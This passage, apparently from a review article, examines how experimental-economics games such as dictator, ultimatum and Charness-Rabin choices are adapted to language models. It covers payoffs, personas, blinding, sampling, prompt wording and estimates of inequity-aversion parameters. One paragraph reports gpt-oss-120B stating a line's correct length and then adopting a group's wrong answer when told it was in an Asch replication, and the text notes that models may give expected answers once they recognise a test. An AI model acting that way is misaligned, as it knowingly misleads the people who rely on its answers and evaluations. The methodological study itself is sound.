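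Simon Gächter, Daniele Nosenzo and Martin Sefton reached the opposite conclusion in a direct comparison, *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior: Social Norms or Social Preferences?* (2013). An employer paid wages to two workers, who then chose in turn how much costly effort to exert on the employer's behalf. The second worker tended to work harder after seeing the first work harder, even though the first worker's effort did not affect the second's pay. Inequity aversion predicts this because the second worker compares payoffs with the first, but so does a norm of doing as much as one's colleagues.

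To separate the two, Gächter and colleagues collected appropriateness ratings with Krupka and Weber's method and included both the ratings and the payoff gaps in one statistical model. The payoff gaps explained the second worker's effort better than the ratings did. When they changed the game so that the two accounts made different predictions, the results again favoured inequity aversion. Their test covers one kind of workplace game, but unlike most of the other experiments, it measures the norm and still finds that payoffs matter.

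### The dispute over norms and preferences

Economists who explain sharing by preferences over outcomes can point to evidence that people choose consistently, respond sensibly to the price of sharing, and remain the same type for months or years. The main evidence against this explanation comes from experiments that hold payoffs fixed, and Capraro and colleagues base their argument for moral preferences on those results.

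Andreoni and Miller had proposed a compromise in which people might have well-behaved preferences over payoffs in any given setting, but those preferences might shift systematically with features such as anonymity or wording. On this view, List's dictators care about recipients, but less so once taking is possible. However, someone has to say in advance which features shift preferences and in which direction. Otherwise, the account has the same weakness as a norm explanation with no independent ratings.

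Norm compliance also does not easily explain why so many people in the same room, with the same instructions, follow different standards as the price of giving changes. If people differed only in how much weight they put on rules, some would be more generous than others, but that would not lead one person to equalise payoffs and another to maximise the total. A supporter of the norm explanation would have to add that people hold different norms, and Krupka and Weber's method is poorly suited to showing this because it is designed to find the view people share.

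Another view is that the two sides describe the same thing. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's title expresses the idea that people behave socially because they care about norms, and a stable taste for following norms can enter a utility function like any other taste. Someone with this taste could satisfy GARP, return a trustor's money and show the same weights three months later. The taste is itself a social preference if that term covers any lasting motive that makes people sacrifice money in social settings.

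This disagreement is partly about words, but a preference for following norms, however stable, still concerns the action rather than what the recipient gets. The giving it produces will therefore stop if the custom changes.

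## What changes when the subject is a language model

Experiments on people work because the participants want the money, act as themselves, believe the instructions and decide separately from one another. A researcher can't assume any of this about a language model. Most of these assumptions have workable substitutes, but each substitute changes what the experiment measures.

### What counts as the model's own payoff

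Economists pay participants so that generosity costs them money. This relies on induced value, the principle that an experimenter can decide what each action is worth to people if they prefer more money to less. A model can't spend its winnings, so the *s* in the utility functions has no obvious meaning.

Researchers have not settled on a substitute for real payment. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published studies. Four described a hypothetical payment scheme to the model, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In the paper's own tests on four models, hypothetical payment did not substantially change how consistently the models chose, but those tests did not measure generosity.

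The "own payoff" in a prompt could be any of three things. One involves a principal, the person or company an agent acts for.

| Own payoff | What a gift costs | What keeping everything could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical tokens | A smaller number beside the word "you" | The model treated the game as a scoring problem |
| A principal's money | Money that belongs to someone else | Loyalty to the principal |
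| A resource the agent needs | Some of its ability to do its task | Commitment to the task |

Tokens have some effect on most models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. They recorded the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 on their scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when they belonged to a human. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98 respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 whoever received them.

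They then attached consequences to the tokens. Each token would bring a human recipient $10, while more tokens would bring an AI recipient more processors or steer its later answers more strongly towards helpful behaviour. Eight of the nine models responded, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were towards caution.

This is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks, because the choices involved risk rather than sharing. The prompts also asked models to estimate what a human would prefer, so a model's extra caution may reflect its belief that people dislike risk. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have treated each choice as an arithmetic problem. If it did the same in a dictator game, it would keep everything, because that maximises the number labelled as its own.

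A model may also lack a preference that the experimenter assumes it has. In one scenario, Opus 5 could accept the right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of getting 80 or 10. In a response that Mikaelson and colleagues quote, it took the 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake.

With a principal's money, the utility function needs a third party:

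*U* = *ar* + *pm* + *wo*,

where *r* is the agent's own resources, *m* is the principal's money, *o* is the recipient's payoff, and *a*, *p* and *w* are the weights on them. When the agent divides the principal's money, *r* doesn't change, so its choices can reveal only the ratio *w*/*p*. An agent that gives nothing may care little about the recipient or a great deal about the principal. A game with the agent's own tokens measures *w*/*a* instead, and nothing guarantees that the two ratios are similar. A model that shares play money freely may still bargain hard with a client's.

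A sacrifice is less hypothetical when an agent gives up a resource it needs to keep running. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulated community of agents, each agent spends energy whenever it generates text, earns energy from jobs or donations, and shuts down when it has none left. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a similar rule on a grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent that gives energy away in such a setting can do less afterwards, however it interprets the word "payoff". Even so, the larger models in *The Energy Society* spent more energy than they gained, including when the researchers stopped deducting extra energy for model size.

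Giving away a resource is no sacrifice if the model is indifferent to it, so an experimenter should check that the model wants the resource before interpreting a gift. For example, the model could choose between 10 units and 8 for itself while the other player gets 10 either way. None of the payoff-based motives favours taking 8.

### Playing, advising and pretending

A researcher can ask a model how it would divide $10, how a user should divide it, or how a retired nurse would divide it. The first answer is a choice, the second is advice, and the third is a prediction about someone else. These answers may differ, and answers to first- and third-person versions of the same question may differ too, so the researcher cannot pool them as measurements of one preference.

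Giving a model a human persona does not reliably make it behave like a human subject. Ma (2024) found this with dictator games in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, where how closely the models matched people depended on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested 14 personas on four models in five game decisions, and the persona significantly changed the average choice in 35.7% of the comparisons. In a separate set of budget tasks, it never significantly changed how consistently the models chose. A persona can therefore change which preferences a model displays without changing how consistent its choices are.

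A persona prompt may not change behavior in the intended direction. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, told models "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish persona at every level of stakes. The experiment does not show why, but it means we can't assume that a persona simply raises or lowers a model's generosity as described.

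Pay and role-play can also interact, because a model imitating a person may respond to money only because the role calls for it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) is suited to testing this because it crosses an offer of pay with a request to simulate a human, and adds a neutral prompt that mentions neither.

Even without a persona, a system prompt may give the model a role. In the dictator games described earlier, Einwiller and colleagues found that the long prompt written for xAI's Grok chatbot made models from Google, OpenAI and Meta more generous, much as DeepSeek's prompt had. The one written for Claude had little effect. A result obtained with an empty system prompt may therefore not hold for the same model in a commercial product.

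They also wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. The DeepSeek and Claude models almost always stayed close to an even split. Gemini's gifts changed with small differences in wording and grew with the sum at stake, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. One weakness is that each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so a misreading could look like a change in generosity.

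### Will the model believe the instructions?

Experimental economists avoid deceiving participants, partly so that people will believe promises of anonymity. A model has no comparable reason to trust a prompt that promises nobody will see its answer, and it may reasonably doubt the promise, since someone is evidently collecting answers. The idea of one-shot play also fits models poorly, because the same model may answer the same prompt thousands of times, even though a new conversation has no memory of earlier rounds. Its answer is therefore closer to a policy than to a single decision.

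The model may also recognise that it is being tested and give the answer that seems to be expected. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants guess the hypothesis and behave as they think the researcher wants. Demand effects may be a smaller problem in human studies than one might expect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) on more than 12,000 people, in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects.

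Telling a model that it is in a known experiment can greatly change its behavior. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of a line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt said it was in a replication of Asch's experiment. In the conforming answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt.

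Bose cautions that the name "Asch" may have worked as an instruction to conform. Either explanation is a reason not to introduce a dictator game as a study of altruism. Researchers can leave out such names and set the same payoffs inside an ordinary task. They can also test whether the label affects the choice by describing the same allocation as a study of generosity in one prompt and a study of bargaining skill in another. A model that puts a stable weight on the recipient's payoff would give the same amount under both labels.

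### Should the prompt reveal the design?

Researchers normally show each participant one treatment and hide the rest of the design, which is called blinding. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that blinding can spoil an experiment on a model. A human participant's circumstances exist before the experiment begins, but a model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and may do so differently for each treatment.

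In a shopping experiment, GPT-4o mini played a customer who saw one of 40 grocery products at a price between zero and twice the usual one. When asked to supply missing details, the model assumed that competing products cost more, and that the customer had paid more last time, if the price it saw was higher. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while demand in a survey of about 1,000 Americans fell steadily.

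Adding the missing facts to the prompt caused a new problem. Simulated customers who were told a competing price bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival, as if only price mattered. Gui and Toubia therefore recommend unblinding, which means telling the model that the price was drawn at random and giving the range. This reduced prediction errors by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model.

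The same problem could affect a giving experiment. If the prompt says that each dollar given becomes four, a model may infer that the recipient is poor or that a charity is matching donations. A larger gift would then reflect that inference as well as the multiplier.

But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that unblinding the model, by describing the experiment to it, can alter the psychological process under study. Gui and Toubia's comparison is also flawed because their blinded prompt gave the model the role of a customer, while the unblinded one gave it the role of an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may have come from this change of role. They also measured success by how accurately the model predicted people, which doesn't show what the model itself prefers.

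How much of the design to reveal to the model should depend on the treatment. Telling the model that the multiplier was drawn at random from 1, 2 and 4 keeps it from using the value to infer anything about the recipient, and doesn't suggest a right answer. But if the prompt says that half of all prompts promise secrecy, the model can tell that the study is about secrecy, so it is safer to run blinded and unblinded versions and compare them.

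### A hundred answers are not a hundred subjects

By sampling a hundred answers from one model to one prompt, researchers can estimate precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but they learn very little about other wordings or other models. In a human experiment, by contrast, a hundred people who each play once provide a hundred independent observations of a population.

Suppose a researcher writes *K* versions of a prompt and collects *R* answers to each. If the average gift varies across wordings with variance *v*, and repeated answers to one wording vary around their average with variance *q*, the variance of the overall mean is

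*v*/*K* + *q*/(*KR*).

Einwiller and colleagues' design uses ten wordings, each repeated ten times. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points across wordings and 5 across repeats, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Treating the 100 answers as independent would give 1.1, making the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Raising the number of repeats from ten to a thousand would leave the standard error at about 3.2, but using a hundred wordings with one answer each would bring it down to 1.1.

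The variation between repeats also depends on temperature, which the researcher controls. Temperature divides the logits before the model picks a token, so a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common. If a model answers "50" 80% of the time and "40" otherwise at a temperature of 1, it answers "50" 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% at 2. In a structural model, temperature multiplies the noise τ. Raising it makes one subject's answers more random but does not create a population of subjects with different values.

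A model's repeated answers may hardly vary. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured a spread of 0.054 for GPT-4o's decisions in several games and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3's, compared with 0.231 for people's. They used each developer's default temperature, 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek, which may explain part of the difference between the two models. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also reports that models' answers vary far less than people's.

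Rewording adds another kind of variation, some of it hard to justify. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from dollars to cents, and under standard theory it should not change behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten scales, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%. A cooperation rate measured at one scale is therefore a poor summary of Grok's behaviour, although models are not uniquely irrational in this respect, since people also react to stakes.

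Cooperation also changed in different directions for different models. The model and its interaction with the prompt's language accounted for most of the variation in average cooperation. The average over the five models varied less across scales than three of the individual models did, so it described none of them well.

New versions of a model can behave like new subjects. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in the gamble described above, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens on average, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Researchers therefore need to report the exact version and rerun the experiment when it changes. Some newer models are also much less sensitive to wording. Across dozens of rewordings, GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point hardly moved, although Claude Opus 5's still did. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stable models are calculating expected values, which don't depend on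 how the question is worded.

The right unit of observation depends on the claim. It is usually the wording for a claim about one model, and the model for a claim about language models in general. When agents play each other, it is the whole game, because each player reacts to the other. For this reason, Han and colleagues based their main confidence intervals on 10,000 games rather than on the 200,000 decisions they collected.

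### The format of the question

How the questions are presented to a model can matter as much as the payoffs. Wang, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B divide points between themselves and another player at 25 different exchange rates. They scored each set of choices from 0 to 1 for consistency with the axioms of revealed preference, where 1 means no violations. All four models scored at least 0.968 when they answered one question at a time with the earlier exchanges still visible. When all 25 questions were in one prompt, Llama's score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889, while the scores of the two larger models barely changed.

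They also replaced open answers with a list of 21 options. This lowered the consistency of Llama and Qwen again. In a separate set of games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, using a list significantly changed the average answer in 11 of 20 model-decision pairs. The order of the options can have its own effect.

Based on these results and on practice in human experiments, they recommend default temperatures, a fixed random seed, no persona unless the research requires one, and open answers. They also advise researchers to describe the usual payment scheme, include examples and comprehension questions for complex tasks, ask multiple questions one at a time, and report how often the model fails to give a valid answer.

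These rules make studies easier to compare, but two of them need care when the aim is to identify a motive. A model that can see its earlier answers may be consistent because it copies them, so at least some questions should be asked in fresh conversations. Worked examples may suggest a norm, especially if they show an even split.

### Which norm applies to a model?

Testing norm compliance requires appropriateness ratings, and the obvious source is people's ratings of human dictators. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Paweł Niszczota and Elia Antoniou tested whether those ratings carry over to models. They used Krupka and Weber's rating method in two experiments with a total of 2,658 people.

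In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each of eleven ways of dividing £10 was. Half rated the choices of a human dictator, and half rated the choices of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the even split, as less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's rating was 0.20 lower for giving £5 and 0.10 lower for giving nothing. It was slightly higher for giving all £10, though that difference could be chance.

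In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of £6 or more out of £10 when a model had made it on someone's behalf than when a human had made it. For low offers, their judgments did not reliably differ between human and model proposers. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a delegate to be neither stingy nor too generous, because excessive generosity is unfair to the person it represents. People did not object when a model rejected offers on someone's behalf.

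In Krupka and Weber's utility function, lowering every rating by the same amount would not change choices, but the ratings for models fell unevenly. The gap in rated appropriateness between giving £5 and giving nothing was about 0.10 smaller for a model than for a human. A norm-follower whose weight γ on appropriateness is 4 would therefore be willing to give up about 40p less to make the even split. A researcher who used the human ratings would overestimate this amount and might mistake the shortfall for a weaker concern for norms.

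Even these ratings fit only a model that divides someone else's money. They may not apply when the tokens are supposedly the model's own, or when it is advising a user or playing a nurse. Raters therefore need to judge the exact situation in the prompt, including who owns the money and whom the model represents. A model may also have learned a standard from its developer that differs from what the British and American public expects.

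## Preference parameters estimated from language models' allocation choices

Economists have begun to fit standard utility functions to language models' choices, and at first sight the results suggest that most models' choices favor equality far more than people's do. Most of these estimates come from Cook and colleagues, who tested ten models that anyone can download: three each from Mistral and Microsoft, two from Meta, and one each from Google and the research institute AllenAI. They left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because results from them are hard to reproduce.

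### Offers when refusal costs nothing

In their version of the dictator game, the recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. A selfish dictator should therefore offer nothing, whatever it expects the recipient to do.

Cook and colleagues asked the question in three ways. The first-person prompt used the words "must be divided between us" for the pot, which made the user the recipient. The third-person prompt described a two-player bargaining game and made the model Player A. The advisor prompt described the same game and asked the model to help Player A choose. Each model gave 120 answers. The table shows the approximate offers implied by the study's regressions when the prompt did not ask for a reason.

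| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
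| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered almost nothing as advisors and about half as Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's role. But of the three prompts, only the advisor prompt says that Player A wants as many points as possible, so these models may simply have obeyed that sentence.

The same sentence makes the advisor prompt a rough test of comprehension. If a player wants points, an advisor who understood the rules would recommend offering nothing, yet Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Mistral v0.3 recommended offering about half. They may have misread the rules or given the customary answer without working through them. Concern for Player B could also explain the advice, but only if the models disregarded the aim of the player they were advising.

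The models' reasons also suggest that they confused the game with the ultimatum game, where refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 defended its 40% offer by saying such offers are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3 made the selfish choice but justified it with the textbook argument for the ultimatum game: "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, correctly stated that it would keep the whole pot after a refusal. It apparently didn't use this rule when choosing its offer of 45%, which it made partly so that both sides would have an incentive to accept.

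If a model believes that a refusal would reduce its own payoff, a generous offer may be self-interested, and a researcher who fits a preference parameter to that offer would mistake self-interest for inequality aversion. Asking the model what Player A receives after a refusal would have helped detect this belief, but the prompts included no comprehension questions. Cook and colleagues ran a comparison called the pie game, in which the recipient chooses which of the two shares to take. Offers were close to half in all eight models they report. However, half is both the fair and the selfish offer in that game, so a model could offer half without understanding the rules.

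The first-person prompt can be used to check whether models share to please the user. If they did, they should have offered most when the user was the recipient, but both Mistral Small models offered much less to the user than to Player B. This is easier to explain if the models were following a script from published experiments, because a bargaining game between Players A and B looks more like one of those experiments. Phi 4 and Maverick offered more to the user than to Player B, so the explanation may differ between models.

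### Disguises, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as ordinary business. In the foreign-exchange version, a trader holds a currency position and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of *p*. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The arithmetic is the same as in the dictator game, but offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models always answered zero. The models' reasoning also referred less to the academic literature on these games.

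We would expect this if the original offers came from a script, but the disguise also changed several other things. An institutional buyer is probably richer than the trader, so an inequity-averse agent has no reason to give it a discount. A trader who sells below the market price also violates a professional norm. And because the model is asked what the trader should do, its answer is advice. Cook and colleagues chose their disguises partly to increase social distance, and say that finding effective ones took substantial trial and error. The result therefore shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not which feature of it is responsible.

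Other disguises had mixed effects. In prompts about a landlord who could reduce a tenant's rent, Phi 4's answers fell to between 6% and 16%, while Gemma 3's rose from zero to about 13%. One of the two landlord prompts asked the model to predict the landlord's offer, so part of the change may come from asking for a prediction.

In another version, the user had Japanese yen to sell and could offer a discount to either a best friend or an acquaintance. Phi 4 suggested a discount of about 53% and OLMo 2 about 39%. Changing the buyer from an acquaintance to a best friend moved the offer by no more than about two percentage points in any of the five models. This comparison is cleaner than the foreign-exchange one because only the relationship changes. Such a small difference is a little surprising if the models were imitating how people treat their friends, though an agent that weighs everyone's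 payoff equally would also offer both buyers the same discount.

Personas affected offers much less than the setting did. Cook and colleagues drew 60 fictional people from a synthetic NVIDIA dataset and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and at most 6% in any other model's. Once given a persona, Gemma 3 also no longer offered zero every time. The other models mostly kept their near-equal offers but changed their explanations to suit the character, as Mistral did when it appealed to an accountant's professional values. This is another reason to distrust the explanations models give for their choices.

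In the last intervention, Cook and colleagues used a control vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs. To build it, they wrote pairs of foreign-exchange prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model played the ordinary dictator game. Offers fell when they pushed the model towards "rational" and rose when they pushed it towards "fair". At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split.

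The vector worked in a game that was not used to build it, so it captured something more general than a single prompt. But it was built from pairs of instructions about what kind of agent to be, so it may represent "give the fair answer" rather than any weight on the recipient's payoff. A researcher could tell these apart by checking whether the vector makes the model respond more to what the recipient gains from each unit.

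### Turning the offers into weights

To estimate preferences, Cook and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the pot set to 1. In the usual notation, where β is the weight on being ahead and α the weight on being behind, an offer of *p* has the value

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − β·max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − α·max(2*p* − 1, 0).

They divided the possible offers into steps of one tenth and applied the logit rule described earlier, with noise τ. They then found the values of α, β and τ that made the observed offers most likely.

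The published estimates use α for the weight on being ahead and β for the weight on being behind, the reverse of the usual notation, and are all given as natural logarithms. The published "α" of 1.303 for OLMo 2 is therefore a β of about 3.7 in the usual notation. The table converts all the estimates to the usual notation, without logarithms. Its last column gives another value of β that fits the same offers exactly as well if α is zero and the noise is smaller.

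| Model | Estimated β (ahead) | Estimated α (behind) | Equally good β if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
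| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |

The table includes the last column because, as explained earlier, offers in this game determine only (2β − 1)/τ and (1 + 2α)/τ. For Mistral Small 3.1, these ratios are about 7.0 and 17.7. The published estimates give these values with τ = 0.29, but β = 0.85, α = 0.38 and τ = 0.1 give about the same ratios. Cook and colleagues cite the low estimated noise as evidence that the model fits well, but the offers don't determine the noise either.

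Eight of the nine models have an estimated β above 1. For seven of them, a value below 1 fits just as well. OLMo 2 is the exception, because it offered more than half more readily than it offered less than half. A β below 1 can match its offers only if α is negative, which would mean that OLMo 2 values the other player's gains even when it is behind.

### The comparison with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people usually are. They compare the models' logged α and β with human values of −0.86 and −0.71 from a 2022 meta-analysis, which are 0.42 and 0.49 before taking logs.

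The source, a July 2022 draft of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, reports average human weights of 0.43 on being behind and 0.29 on being ahead. The 0.42 roughly matches the average for being behind, but Cook and colleagues compare it with their own weight on being ahead. Their 0.49 matches neither average. In the later version of the meta-analysis, the averages are 0.47 for being behind and 0.33 for being ahead.

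Correcting the comparison lowers the weight people put on being ahead from 0.42 to about 0.3, which makes the difference between models and people look larger. But the size of that difference means little, because the offers can't determine the models' exact preference weights. A safer conclusion is that offers near half require a β above 0.5, which is higher than the human average of 0.33. Even this assumes that the models understood the rules and that inequality aversion caused their offers.

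Fewer estimates come from the ultimatum game. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play both roles with stakes from 2 to 10 units, repeating each setup 100 times. They estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, played only gambling games, so the paper has no inequality estimate for it.

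Their α of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with Gemma's behaviour, because Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 must have an α of at most 0.125, while one who accepts 1 out of 3 can have any α up to 1. The estimate may be an average over different stakes, which would make it a poor description of Gemma's choices when the stakes are high.

The β comes from Gemma's average offer as proposer, so any increase in offers made to avoid refusal inflates it. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names, average offers stayed between 46% and 48% for every pairing. A selfish proposer who expects people to refuse low offers could make the same offers.

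Corazzini and colleagues also describe Gemma as unusual because its β exceeds its α, and as much less averse to being behind than people are. Both claims depend on older human benchmarks. In the final version of their meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi found that α, the weight on being behind, exceeded β in only 57 of 140 pairs of human estimates. Their average human α was 0.467, almost the same as Gemma's 0.454.

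### Would a model destroy its own money?

An agent with a β above 1 would throw away its own money to reduce its lead, so Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values. None of the 144 human estimates of β that Nunnari and Pozzi collected exceeds 1.

No published experiment appears to have given a language model this choice, though one would be easy to run. The other player would have nothing, and the model could either keep 10 units or discard some of them, which would benefit no one. If the model kept all 10, its β would have to be below 1, whatever its offers in a dictator game had suggested.

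In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models could pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly with another person. GPT models punished very unequal divisions more often than people did, and DeepSeek-V3 punished at a high rate almost regardless of the cost. But a model might punish unfairness out of reciprocity or to follow a norm, so its willingness to punish doesn't show that it would destroy its own advantage.

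Results from a task without punishment suggest the opposite. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods among other people. In one problem with a single exactly equal allocation, 32.6% of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models usually preferred efficient allocations, and increasing the inequality did not change this. The models had no stake of their own, so the results don't directly measure β, but they make it less likely that the models are generally willing to destroy value for equality.

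### Choices between equality and the total

Charness and Rabin's games can show more than a fixed-sum dictator game because the total payoff varies between options. Horton and colleagues gave six of them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model, 100 times each. In one type of choice, the model could take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700.

Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total payoff, while Llama tended to choose the larger payoff for itself. Each model was fairly consistent. None closely matched the human results, even though the original paper was almost certainly in their training data, so the models were not just reproducing the published percentages. They could still have been following a simple rule, such as treating the question as a sum to maximise.

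These defaults show why an even split is a poor guide to motives. A concern for the total payoff gives a dictator no reason to share a fixed pot, so a model that chooses efficiently in these games must have another reason to split one equally. Cook and colleagues also ran their dictator experiments on different models, so the equal splits they found don't necessarily conflict with the efficient choices here.

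Horton and colleagues then added one-sentence personas, telling a model that it cared only about fairness between the players, only about their total payoff, or only about its own payoff. The models nearly always chose the option that matched the sentence. They could evidently work out which option each motive favours, so arithmetic errors alone don't explain their default choices. But a single instruction was enough to replace whatever had produced those defaults.

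The main exception was a game in which the model could accept 200 while the other player got 800, or leave both with nothing. DeepSeek and Llama failed to choose the equal outcome, in which both got nothing, even when told to care only about fairness. In this game the model can be behind the other player but not ahead. Any agent with an α above one third should leave both with nothing, and all the published estimates of α from Cook and colleagues are above 1. Running this game on their models would therefore test those estimates directly.

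Horton and colleagues looked for the mixture of personas that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% efficient, 10% inequity-averse and 53% self-interested. For the other three models, the inequity-averse share was zero. They then used the mixtures to predict human choices in two-stage games that they had not used for fitting. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them, which still corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points. This error measures how well the models can simulate people, not what the models themselves prefer.

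### Consistency is not enough

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether any stable utility function could explain GPT-3.5's choices before trying to estimate one. They gave the model budgets to allocate in four domains: risk, time, food, and money shared with another person. They scored its answers by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all violations of GARP, with 1 meaning no violations. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports average scores above 0.997 in every domain, so the average reduction needed was less than 0.3%. Human subjects scored lower.

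These scores hardly changed with temperature or with the age and gender in the prompt, but they changed with the wording of the choices. Wang and colleagues took the budget tasks they gave to four newer models, described earlier, from this experiment. Professional roles may matter more than age and gender did. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as "economist" substantially reduced consistency with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

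A high score means only that some utility function fits the choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when such a function exists. A program that always hands over half its points would also pass, even though it never calculates what the recipient will get.

Language models are especially likely to pass this way because their answers vary so little. A high score could come from either a preference or a rule, though a low score would be evidence against a stable weight on other people's payoffs.

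The dictator offers raise the same problem. Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because offers did not depend on the pot's size. But the models had to answer with a proportion between 0 and 1, so a model that always wrote 0.5 would count as consistent without considering the money. They also acknowledge that Fehr and Schmidt's formula is flexible enough to explain essentially any behaviour in their game.

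In their second, more demanding experiment, the model played an unemployed worker who had to accept or reject wage offers. They used its decisions to estimate its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it valued future income. They varied the unemployment benefit, the distribution of wages and the chance that the game would end. Even with the wording held fixed, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for most models. Although the experiment concerned patience rather than generosity, it suggests that apparent stability in the dictator game may partly reflect how little that game varied.

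Models do even worse on moral questions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models for their views on five issues, such as whether to use personal data without consent for a large public benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers, so agreeing more with one statement could require changing its answer to another. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers, compared with about two expected by chance. The 100 combinations often left out a model's preferred answers, which may have caused some of the failures.

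Seror warns that even the consistent models may be imitating moral discourse. The preferred answers of these seven models were close to neutral, between 2.2 and 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model could achieve much of this consistency by choosing the most neutral combination available, without having any view about the issues.

### Newer models

Researchers do not appear to have published estimates of α and β for the leading models of 2026. The models in the studies above are older or much smaller, and results from one generation may not apply to the next.

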